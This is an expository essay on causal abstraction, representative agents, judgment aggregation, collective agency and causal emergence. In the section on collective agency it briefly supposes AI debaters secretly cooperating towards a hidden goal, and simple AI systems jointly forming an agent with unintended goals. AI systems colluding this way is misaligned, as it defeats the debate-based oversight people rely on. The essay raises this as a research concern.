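In one task, a network sees two pairs of items and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Suppose both pairs match in input P, but the left pair doesn't match in input Q. Running the algorithm on P with the left pair's result copied from Q changes its answer from yes to no. Researchers make the same kind of swap in the network by copying part of its internal activity from one run into another. Interchange intervention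 accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The network usually doesn't store the result for the left pair in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore look for an invertible map that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

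Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
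5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps of values that some input could produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. Roughly, it holds because a swap tends to create a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, so the map can convert that combination into any pattern of activity, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answer.

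Their experiments suggest that researchers can find such maps in practice. On the matching task, a neural network used as the map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the two names. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, although untrained models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy from the start. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

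On the matching task, an algorithm that starts by copying the first item stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, since the theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps, just as a ban on tailored utility functions stops every behaviour from counting as goal-directed. But the restriction needs its own justification. The usual justification for linear maps is that networks appear to store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists commonly make the same assumption when they compare brains with models, though some find it too permissive and others too strict. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly,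 but the paper reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable this way.

The evidence for linear storage is partly circular if researchers collect it with methods that assume linearity. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this. They find it natural to favour linear maps because those maps track what the model can really do, but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

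Another option is to penalize the map for complexity, as Orseau and colleagues do with hypotheses about agents. A map that has to contain the whole algorithm would then gain little from matching it. Researchers who trained simple classifiers to read information out of networks debated similar penalties for years without agreeing on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. A rougher check is to try the same type of map on an untrained network. If it matches the algorithm as well there as on a trained network, a good match is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

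The most convincing justification is predictive power. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map therefore could not be used to predict what an intervention would do to a sentence with new names, as a coarse description should allow. This gives a reason to reject the map without assuming anything about how networks store information. Testing on new sentences is not enough, because the same kind of map did well on them when the names were familiar. The test must also change something the map could have memorised, such as the names.

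## Describing a group as a single agent

People often talk about groups as if they were individuals, saying that a country wants lower tariffs or that a company has changed its strategy. Such descriptions leave out nearly everything about the members. They can also fail because a group may not behave consistently, even if every member does.

### The representative consumer

Many economic models replace all the consumers in an economy with a single representative consumer, who has everyone's income and buys everything they buy. In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman worked out when this gives the right totals. Let D_i(p, y_i) be what consumer i buys at prices p with income y_i. The representative consumer's purchases D must satisfy

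D(p, Σ y_i) = Σ D_i(p, y_i)

for every way of dividing up the total income. Moving a pound from one person to another doesn't change the left side, so it must not change the right side either. This is only possible if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, however rich they are. An Engel curve is a graph of someone's spending on a good against their income, so Gorman's condition is that everyone's Engel curves for a good are straight lines with the same slope.

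Suppose one person spends all her money on tea and another spends all his on coffee.

| Year | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Tea drinker's income | Coffee drinker's income | Joint purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | £10 | £40 | 10 tea, 20 coffee |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | £40 | £10 | 20 tea, 10 coffee |

The two people spend £50 between them each year. In year 1 they buy 10 tea and 20 coffee, when the year 2 purchases would have cost only £40. A single consumer who did this would seem to prefer the year 1 purchases. In year 2 the year 1 purchases would have cost only £40, which suggests the opposite preference. No single consumer with stable tastes would make both choices, although each of the two people is consistent.

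If the two always had equal incomes, their joint purchases would match those of one person who spends half her money on each drink. Total income, like total cholesterol, therefore predicts well only while its parts keep the same ratio.

Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) report in *Revealed Preference and Aggregation* that data on individual consumers have given strong evidence against the representative consumer. They note that most tests of this kind also rely on statistical assumptions about the shape of Engel curves, and they propose tests that use only prices and purchases. In *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, Muellbauer (1976) keeps more information in the model by replacing total income with a "representative income" that depends on how income is distributed. This allows for curved Engel curves and some differences in taste.

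A model with a representative consumer may predict purchases correctly and still be a poor guide to people's welfare. Gorman wrote that such a consumer might well be happy when the people he represents are miserable.

Many economists skip Gorman's question and simply assume one agent with the same type of utility function as a person. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a group rarely inherits its members' type. One of their examples concerns relative risk aversion, which measures how cautious someone is about gambling a given share of their money. Suppose that two people each have the same relative risk aversion at any scale, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. They receive every reward x jointly and judge it by the average of their utilities. The pair's risk aversion is then

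(0.2x^−0.2 + 0.8x^−0.8) / (x^−0.2 + x^−0.8)

The pair's caution is 0.5 for a reward of 1, 0.32 for a reward of 10 and 0.24 for a reward of 100. An economist who measured it with small rewards and assumed it was constant would overestimate it for large ones.

If people receive separate rewards and the representative agent considers only the average reward, the condition is much stricter. Jackson and Yariv prove that everyone's utility must then increase linearly with their reward, so nobody can be averse to risk. The pair with joint rewards is still an agent in the ordinary sense, because an average of utility functions is itself a utility function, but it need not have the same form as the members' own.

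### The discursive dilemma

Groups also have to form joint judgments. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

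Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that he isn't liable. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the problem to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the more general version the "discursive dilemma".

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike, then for some of those combinations it fails to give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

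The case of the three judges shows why. Because the procedure treats all judges alike and all questions alike, it must give the same answer to any two statements with the same number of supporters. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must hold that the defendant is liable, since it has to take a side on every question. But liability implies a valid contract, which the court has rejected.

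An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a group expects it to accept what follows from its earlier judgments, and the dilemma shows how this expectation can fail. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. A single rational person who had made the first two decisions and didn't want to borrow would vote yes. But a different majority can decide each vote, so the party may well vote no.

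The vote totals on each issue aren't enough to predict the outcome either. If the same two judges had cast the votes for "valid contract" and the votes for "breach," they would also have formed a majority for liability.

Groups can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. A court could vote only on the contract and the breach, and derive its verdict from the results. This no longer treats all questions the same way, and it can lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable, but no employee accepts all three points, so all of them oppose the sacrifice. A group could also let one person decide, and its judgments would then be as consistent as that person's.

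Sometimes the members' views prevent the dilemma. Suppose an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side and everyone who says no stands on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so an observer can describe the group as a single agent with that person's judgments. The description fails if a question divides the members in some other way.

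### Counting opinions

Even a group with no joint judgments may have a closed coarse description. In the voter model, a simple model of how opinions spread, each person holds opinion 0 or 1. At every step, a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* (2012) uses this model to examine when an observer can ignore who holds which opinion and track only how many people hold each. Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011), in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, answer such questions by testing for lumpability.

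If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the count passes the test. With N people, of whom k hold opinion 1, the chance that k rises by one is

(N − k)/N × k/(N − 1)

and the chance that it falls by one is the same. Neither depends on which k people hold opinion 1. For four people with k = 1, both chances are 0.25.

If the four people are instead arranged in a star, the person in the centre is a neighbour of the other three, who have no other neighbours. The forecast for k = 1 then depends on which of them holds opinion 1.

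| Who holds opinion 1 | Chance that the count rises | Chance that it falls | Chance that everyone ends up with opinion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if all are neighbours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| The person in the centre | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One of the outer three | 0.08 | 0.25 | 17% |

The total number of people who hold opinion 1 is therefore no longer enough to make the best forecast. In this star, an observer could restore closure by recording the central person's opinion and the number of outer people who hold opinion 1, because swapping two outer people changes nothing. For 101 people, this description has 202 states, while a full list of opinions has more than 10³⁰. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) studies the voter model on networks with this kind of symmetry. An irregular network may have no such symmetry.

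The voter model also shows that a description of a group can be closed without treating the group as an agent. When everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the count is always as likely to rise as to fall, so saying that the group "wants" to agree on opinion 1 would not improve any forecast.

### When a group counts as an agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) combine the intentional stance with causal abstraction to define when a group is an agent. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but their definitions apply to any group.

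Jørgensen and colleagues use models that contain variables, such as where the cheese is and which way a mouse goes, and the mechanism that produces each variable. The mouse's mechanism is its policy, a rule that gives its move for everything it might see or smell. A mechanism's context is all the other mechanisms. A mechanism is an agent with utility function U if, in every context, it picks a policy with the highest expected U. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a best response, and they also allow other standards of rationality.

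By this definition, anything can be described as an agent with a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are two contexts in which it responds differently to the same inputs. Suppose an experimenter who has always put cheese behind a door marked with a circle starts putting it behind a door marked with a square. A mouse that switches doors is a non-trivial agent, but a mouse that would keep choosing the circle wherever the experimenter put the cheese is not.

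This second condition excludes rocks and fixed rules, but a mechanism that changes its policy haphazardly between contexts still satisfies it with a constant utility function.

A group is a collective agent if a coarse model that replaces the group with one agent is a causal abstraction of the model of its members. The permitted interventions now replace mechanisms, for example by changing the rule for where the cheese goes. After each intervention, the two models must give the same possible outcomes. When the members respond to one another, those outcomes are the Nash equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own policy.

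A group whose members share a goal may still not act like a single agent. Suppose two friends are each choosing between two cafés. Both get 1 if they meet at the first, 2 if they meet at the second and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the second café is best, but meeting at the first is also an equilibrium, because a friend who switched alone would get 0. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the second café, so the single-agent model leaves out the possibility that they meet at the first. The model becomes correct if each friend chooses assuming that the other will adapt to that choice.

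### The actor and the critic

A group can also pursue a goal that no member has. Actor-critic algorithms, a common way to train AI systems by reward, have two parts. The actor chooses an action, which affects the environment's state and therefore the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility increases as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward.

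So neither part has the reward itself as its goal. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither has any incentive to influence the state. Yet the system as a whole seems to have such an incentive, since it takes actions that lead to high-reward states. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could draw the system as a single agent instead, but hadn't explained what would justify this.

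In one example, action A opens a door with probability 0.2 and action B opens it with probability 0.7. The probability of a reward is 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is closed.

| | Critic's prediction for A | Critic's prediction for B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door is better | 0.26 | 0.66 | B |
| The two rewards swapped | 0.74 | 0.34 | A |

A single agent that wanted the reward would also choose B at first and switch to A after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all values of these probabilities, so the one-agent model is a causal abstraction of the actor and critic. This justifies saying that the whole system pursues the reward.

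The one-agent model doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because it has no variable for it. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66 before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing B and the one-agent model would be wrong. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria rather than learning, so the result doesn't cover how the system behaves while the critic is still adjusting to a change.

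### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also give a condition under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent. Their Proposition 16 concerns strong abstractions, in which every intervention on the coarse model has a fine counterpart. It makes two assumptions:

1. The coarse model keeps all the information in the inputs to the group's decision, so different fine inputs always become different coarse inputs.
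2. Each member's mechanism is fixed, which means that it stays the same in every context.

The group is then at most a trivial agent in the coarse model. Any two contexts in the coarse model have counterparts in the fine model, and by the second assumption the members follow the same rules in both counterparts, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. By the first assumption, these inputs all remain distinct in the coarse model, so the group's response to each coarse input is the same in both contexts.

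The foraging animal from the discussion of closure shows what can happen when the first assumption fails. When an observer merged its two hungry states, the animal seemed to change its policy in a richer environment, although only the mixture of those states had changed. Similarly, a group whose members follow fixed rules can seem to adapt if an observer summarises its inputs too coarsely.

Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a first example of such a theorem. One possible use is in AI debate, where two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can tell who is right. Debate could fail if the debaters worked together towards some other goal, which a theorem of this kind might help rule out. But the second assumption is strong, because members that adapt to one another don't meet it.

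### Five countries and a thousand voters

To measure how well an agent description fits a group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. The first two terms are the benefit of polluting, which grows more slowly as q rises and eventually falls, and the last is the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. Interventions reduce the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

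The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in A/B for each country. Jørgensen and colleagues then tested the model's predictions of pollution on 500 new interventions. The baseline predicts the usual level of pollution for every intervention.

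| Voting method | Error of country-as-agent model | Error of baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function. If one citizen has a = 0.4 and another has a = 0.6, their combined utility function has A = 1, and a tax that lowers the first citizen's a by 0.1 lowers A to 0.9. The country can therefore be described exactly as a single agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

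In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. An intervention can change who the middle voter is, so adding up preferences no longer gives the exact answer. But with about 100 or more voters in each country, the voters closest to the middle one usually want nearly the same thing, which probably explains why the error stays small.

A random dictator is one citizen chosen at random, whose preferences the country then follows. The model has to predict pollution without knowing who will be chosen. If we leave out the harm from pollution, the ranges in the simulation allow one citizen's ideal pollution level to be more than three times another's, while an intervention can lower anyone's ideal by at most 29%. Pollution therefore depends far more on who is chosen than on the intervention. The network probably also learned chance patterns in the draws from its training examples, which would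 explain why it did worse than the baseline.

Once a country has chosen a dictator by lot, it behaves exactly like an agent with the dictator's utility function. A permanent dictator would give the country stable goals, but choosing a new one at every vote gives it new goals each time, so no description of it as a single agent with fixed goals can predict it well.

The 88.6% for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. When the network sets A/B for one country, it can use the preferences of citizens in all five. With the other parameters fixed, A/B values can be chosen to reproduce any five pollution levels, so a flexible enough network could fit countries that were not agents. Sutter and colleagues raised the same problem about matching networks to algorithms. The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the intervention. A fairer baseline would predict pollution directly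 from citizens' preferences, without giving countries any goals.

Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. They consider VCG voting unrealistic, and they assume that interventions change A/B but not D/B, though VCG is the only case where they know this is true. They suggest that country-level models could help answer questions such as how one country would react if another adopted a certain policy. An experimenter could test the models better by fixing one country's pollution from outside, leaving all the citizens' preferences alone, and checking whether the other countries respond as their supposed goals predict.

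## Causal emergence: can a coarse description be better?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a system's macro-level can give a better account of what causes what than its micro-level, and calls this causal emergence. He accepts that someone who knew everything about the micro-level could presumably predict the system's future. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed the idea in 2013, and *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) connected it to the theory of communication.

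Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives two examples that make the claim plausible. When a signal reaches a neuron, random molecular motion prevents the signal from determining exactly which ions are exchanged, but the signal can still guarantee that the neuron fires. In the second example, a thermostat's reading of 20°C depended on the room's temperature but didn't require the exact state of every particle, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading. A micro-level cause may therefore have many possible effects, and may share an effect with many other causes. Grouping states can remove both kinds of uncertainty, so that each macro-level cause has exactly one effect, which no other macro-level cause produces.

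Hoel compares this to error correction. If noise on a phone line tends to turn certain signals into one another, the sender and receiver can agree to treat those signals as the same. They then have fewer signals to choose from, but the receiver can identify each one correctly.

### Effective information

Hoel measures causal strength by effective information, the mutual information between a system's present and next state when someone sets the present state at random with equal probabilities. For a system with n states,

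EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the present one)

where H is entropy. The first term is large if the system's states lead to many different places. The second is large if the transitions are noisy. Dividing each by log₂ n, the highest possible entropy, gives two scores between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − average H(next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n

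EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same one, and 0 if their effects are spread evenly across all states. The last factor increases with the number of states. A switch that turns a light on and off has an effective information of 1 bit, and a dimmer with 256 distinguishable settings has 8 bits.

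A macro-level always has fewer states than its micro-level, which lowers the last factor. Its overall score can still be higher if determinism rises or degeneracy falls by enough.

### The eight-state chain

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth it always stays where it is. If an experimenter puts the system in each of the eight states with equal probability, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is 3 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, of uncertainty in seven cases out of eight and none in the other, which averages 2.46 bits. Effective information is the difference, 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states leaves two macro-states, each of which always leads to itself, so effective information rises to 1 bit.

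The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a variant in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. It has the same effective information for a different reason.

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Number of states | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states move at random among themselves | 0.18 | 0 | 8 | 0.54 bits |
| Seven states all lead to state 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 8 | 0.54 bits |
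| Either chain, with the seven merged | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |

Merging states removes noise in the first chain and overlap between causes in the second. The difference between the micro-level and macro-level scores grows with the size of the system. If 999 states moved at random among themselves and one stayed the same, the micro-level would score about 0.01 bits, while the macro-level would still score 1 bit.

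Hoel also describes a noiseless network of six logic gates. Its micro-level scores 2.43 bits, because many micro-level states have the same successor, while its best macro-level scores 3 bits.

### Testing both levels in the same way

The two scores come from different experiments, so the higher macro-level score does not violate the data-processing inequality, under which the macro-level cannot contain information that the micro-level lacks. At the macro-level, the experimenter sets the merged state half the time and the eighth state the other half. Hoel defines setting a merged state as setting each of its members equally often, so the experimenter sets each of the first seven original states with probability 1/14 and the eighth with probability 1/2.

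With these weights, the entropy of the next micro-state is 2.40 bits, and knowing the present micro-state leaves 1.40 bits of uncertainty on average, so the micro-level also scores 1 bit. If all eight micro-states are instead set equally often, the merged state is set seven times out of eight, and the macro-level scores only 0.54 bits.

| How often the experimenter sets the eighth state | Micro-level | Macro-level |
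|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), Aaronson objects that the macro-level's higher score is a normalisation issue. If both levels undergo the same interventions, the micro-level never scores lower, because anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state.

Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely someone happens to describe each part of the system. Suppose a better instrument shows that the eighth state is really seven states, and that the system moves among them at random. With 14 micro-states in two groups of seven, the micro-level now scores 1 bit, the same as the macro-level. The causal emergence has disappeared, although the two macro-states behave exactly as before.

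One of Hoel's replies, from 2016, is that nature may act on a system with a regular pattern of inputs, which could correspond to a macro-level. Aaronson answers that the inputs could also follow many other patterns. *A primer on causal emergence*, on Hoel's blog The Intrinsic Perspective, distinguishes causal influence from predictive information. For example, sales of swimwear in June may predict sales of air conditioners in July without causing them. The distinction is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because both rows of the table describe interventions.

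Jansma and Hoel (2025) argue in *Engineering Emergence* that each level should have its own experiment. To find out what a light switch does, people compare "up" with "down" without weighting the two positions by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to weight the switch's positions equally, but it doesn't explain why the micro-level should be tested differently. If one set the atoms to "up" configurations half the time and "down" configurations the other half, their configuration would predict the light at least as well as the switch's position does.

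Hoel and Aaronson agree on more of the mathematics than their exchange suggests. Hoel says that a macro-level gains by "warping" the intervention distribution, and that its score can never exceed the channel capacity of the micro-level, which is the most information that channel can carry under any choice of input probabilities. In another of his examples, six of eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two always lead back to themselves. The full system scores 0.63 bits. Leaving the six random states out of the model raises the score to 1 bit, because the experimenter no longer tests them.

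The interventions available to an experimenter give a better reason for choosing one set of weights over another. In *Causal Geometry*, Chvykov and Hoel (2020) treat finding the best causal model as matching a system's behaviour to those interventions. If the experimenter's only tool is a lever that puts the eight-state chain either into one of the seven states at random or into the eighth, it is natural to weight the lever's two positions equally. The score of 1 bit then describes the system and the lever together, and it could change with a different tool.

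### Merging causes that have different effects

Effective information can also rise when a merger hides real differences. For the foraging animal from the discussion of closure, merging the two hungry states lowers it from 0.24 bits to 0.12 bits. But suppose an animal is in its left burrow, in its right burrow or gone for good. At each step, it leaves for good with probability 0.1 if it is in the left burrow and 0.3 if it is in the right. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be in either burrow next.

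These three states score 0.55 bits. Merging the burrows into "at home" raises the score to 0.61 bits, so this counts as causal emergence. But moving the animal from the left burrow to the right triples its chance of leaving home, even though the macro-state stays the same. Hoel's procedure averages the two chances and gives 0.2, which is wrong for both burrows. It is also wrong as an average across animals if they use one burrow much more than the other.

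Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make this objection in *Causal Emergence*. They compare such macro-states to total cholesterol, whose effect on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol a diet changes. They searched numerically for bad cases and found merged states whose effects differ even more than those of the two burrows. They also question why setting a macro-state should mean averaging equally over all its micro-states, when a real intervention would produce just one of them.

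Eberhardt and Lee also object that the order of simplification can affect the result. They show that under Hoel's method, dropping a variable and then merging states can produce a different model of the same system than merging states first and then dropping the same variable.

The 2025 theory partly addresses the complaint about merging. Before scoring a macro-level, Hoel checks whether it gives the same predictions as the micro-level for where the system will be over the next five steps, from every possible starting state, and discards it if the predictions differ at all. This check would rule out "at home", so it would make a difference for the animal with two burrows. Jansma and Hoel later left the check out, saying that it made no significant difference to their results, but they did not publish the comparison.

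### Does anything new emerge?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, thinks Hoel has shown only epistemic emergence, in which a higher-level description merely explains or predicts better for beings like us. Philosophers distinguish this from ontological emergence, in which new properties or powers appear at a higher level.

His main argument is that nobody can intervene on a macro-state without also intervening on the micro-states that make it up. Putting the eight-state chain into its merged state means putting it into one of the seven micro-states that were merged. Any effect of the macro-level intervention is also an effect of the micro-level one, so the macro-level is only a different description and adds no causal power.

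Dewhurst still sees some value in the result. He suggests that effective information could be a formal way to find what Dennett called real patterns, such as the gliders in the Game of Life.

A reply to a reader on Hoel's blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, describes causal emergence as falling between strong and weak emergence. In 2025 Hoel added that a macro-level can be fully reducible to its micro-level even though its gain in causal strength is not, because that gain comes from reducing uncertainty about causes and effects.

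That reply raises the question of where the uncertainty comes from. Causal emergence is impossible if every micro-state leads with certainty to a different successor, and fundamental physics might work that way. Hoel leaves this open, but answers that only a model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. Scientists' models cover only parts of the world and will always contain noise. This defends the usefulness of macro-levels well, but if the noise exists only because a model leaves things out, Dewhurst's epistemic reading is the natural one.

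### Causal Emergence 2.0

The 2025 theory starts from two basic terms, which Hoel calls causal primitives. He reports that more than a dozen measures of causation, from philosophy, psychology and statistics, combine them in some way, and therefore treats them as axioms. For a cause c and an effect e,

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | c did not occur)

A cause is fully sufficient if the effect always follows it, and fully necessary if nothing else in the system can produce the effect. Determinism generalises sufficiency to a whole system, and low degeneracy does the same for necessity. The new score is

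CP = determinism − degeneracy

which is effective information without the factor for the number of states.

The older theory was used to find the one macro-level with the highest score. The new method starts at the micro-level, merges states step by step, and measures how much each level adds to CP. One of Hoel's examples has eight states, four of which behave identically. Its CP is 0.66 at the micro-level and rises to 1 when those four states are merged. Further merging adds nothing. Hoel says a system has high emergent complexity if its gains in CP are spread over many levels.

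The new score also detects emergence that the old one missed. In a system with two groups of four interchangeable states, effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there was no emergence under the old theory, but CP rises from 0.33 at the fine level to 1 at the coarse level.

Hoel is right that the new theory no longer depends on equal weights. It finds emergence even when each macro-state's weight is the sum of its micro-states' weights, which is the comparison Aaronson asked for. But the eight-state chain shows that the gain now comes from a new normalisation. With a weight of 1/2 on the eighth state, both levels carry 1 bit. CP divides this by log₂ 8 = 3 for the micro-level and by log₂ 2 = 1 for the macro-level, which gives 0.33 and 1.

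Using sufficiency directly avoids the division by log₂ n, but then the two levels are scored on different predictions. With the same weights, the average sufficiency is 0.57 at the micro-level and 1 at the macro-level. The micro-level scores lower because its prediction must specify which of the seven states comes next, while the macro-level prediction is only that the next state will be one of the seven. Someone who knows the micro-state can also make the macro-level prediction with certainty.

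Dropping the number of states also has a drawback. The light switch and the dimmer with 256 settings both score 1, although Hoel had praised effective information in 2016 for telling them apart. He says a modeller who wants a detailed description can put the factor back.

### Building systems with chosen levels

Jansma and Hoel extend the theory from a single path to every possible grouping of a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. They credit a grouping only with how much it beats the best finer grouping below it. In a five-state example with one starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 groupings add anything. The grouping that adds the most puts the start, the cycle and the end states in separate groups, as a person probably would.

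They also show how to use cycles of states to build a system in which only one macro-level adds anything. At each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in its cycle with probability 0.8. Merging part of a cycle doesn't help, but merging all of it produces a macro-state that the system never leaves.

In larger networks, grown to 40 states, the gains depended on how new states attached to existing ones. If new states attached in proportion to the number of connections each existing state already had, the gains were spread across many levels and varied widely between groupings at the same level. If new states favoured well-connected ones more strongly than that, the gains moved towards the coarsest levels. All these systems were simulated, with known transition probabilities, so the results don't show how causal strength is distributed in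 a real brain or organism.

Other researchers have proposed different measures of emergence, including some based on synergy. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to state what such proposals have in common. In its framework, emergence requires a coarse-graining that is permitted for the purpose at hand, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen property, which need not be causal. The paper's examples include the symmetry of polygons and how tightly connected a network is.

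The framework doesn't determine which property matters. Liu and Zhang warn that without independent reasons for choosing one, a claim of emergence may mean only that someone's preferred description scores better on their preferred measure. Aaronson's objection is an example, since the dispute is over which comparison to make.

### Goals as causes

In his essay "Agent Above, Atom Below", Hoel argues that agents causally emerge from the physics beneath them. Suppose a woman walked home because she wanted to. Her exact brain state was enough to send her home, but it wasn't necessary, because she would also have gone if a few neurons had fired differently and she had still wanted to. She wouldn't have gone if she had wanted to stay out. Her wish was therefore closer to being necessary for what she did than her exact brain state was.

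Aaronson said he could hardly find anything in the essay that even the most orthodox reductionist would dispute. He gives the example of scratching his nose because it itched, and sees no conflict between that explanation and the fact that his nose is made of particles that obey the laws of physics. The disagreement on this point is mostly about whether the conclusion is surprising.

Calculating a score for a real agent is hard. If each of the worm's 302 neurons were either on or off, the worm would have more than 10⁹⁰ micro-states, and the calculation would require the transition probabilities from all of them. Hoel has suggested measuring effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to find the scale at which it peaks. Jansma and Hoel propose, without a measurement to support it, that human freedom requires psychology to be one of the levels that add causal strength in the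 brain and body.

A goal must also be a coarse-graining of the agent's internal states before either theory can score it, and not every useful description of an agent is one. Even then, the score covers only the next step and does not measure whether the same goal would predict behaviour in surroundings that the model leaves out.

### Does a higher score mean better forecasts?

A coarse description is no better for an observer who knows the micro-state and the transition probabilities. In the example of the animal with two burrows, merging the burrows raised effective information but worsened the forecast of whether the animal would leave home. If the two burrows are equally common, forecasting 0.2 for both instead of 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other adds 0.047 bits to the average log loss. Liu and Zhang make the general point that a measure can rise while the macro-level's rule for what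 happens next is inaccurate, so they recommend checking closure separately.

Even with closure, the score doesn't measure how well a description forecasts. Suppose a system built using Jansma and Hoel's method has two separate cycles of four states each.

| Description | CP | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| All eight states | 0.76 | 2.28 bits |
| Each cycle merged into one state | 1 | 1 bit |

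The macro-level is closed and has a perfect CP because the system never leaves its cycle. But an observer who knows the micro-state can also predict the next position within the cycle correctly four times in five. The macro-level gives no information about position, so effective information falls.

The weights matter for forecasting too. Without intervention, the original eight-state chain never moves between the group of seven states and the eighth. If it starts among the seven, the macro-level forecast is always right but uninformative, because the macro state never changes. The score of 1 bit depends on someone repeatedly setting the state from outside.

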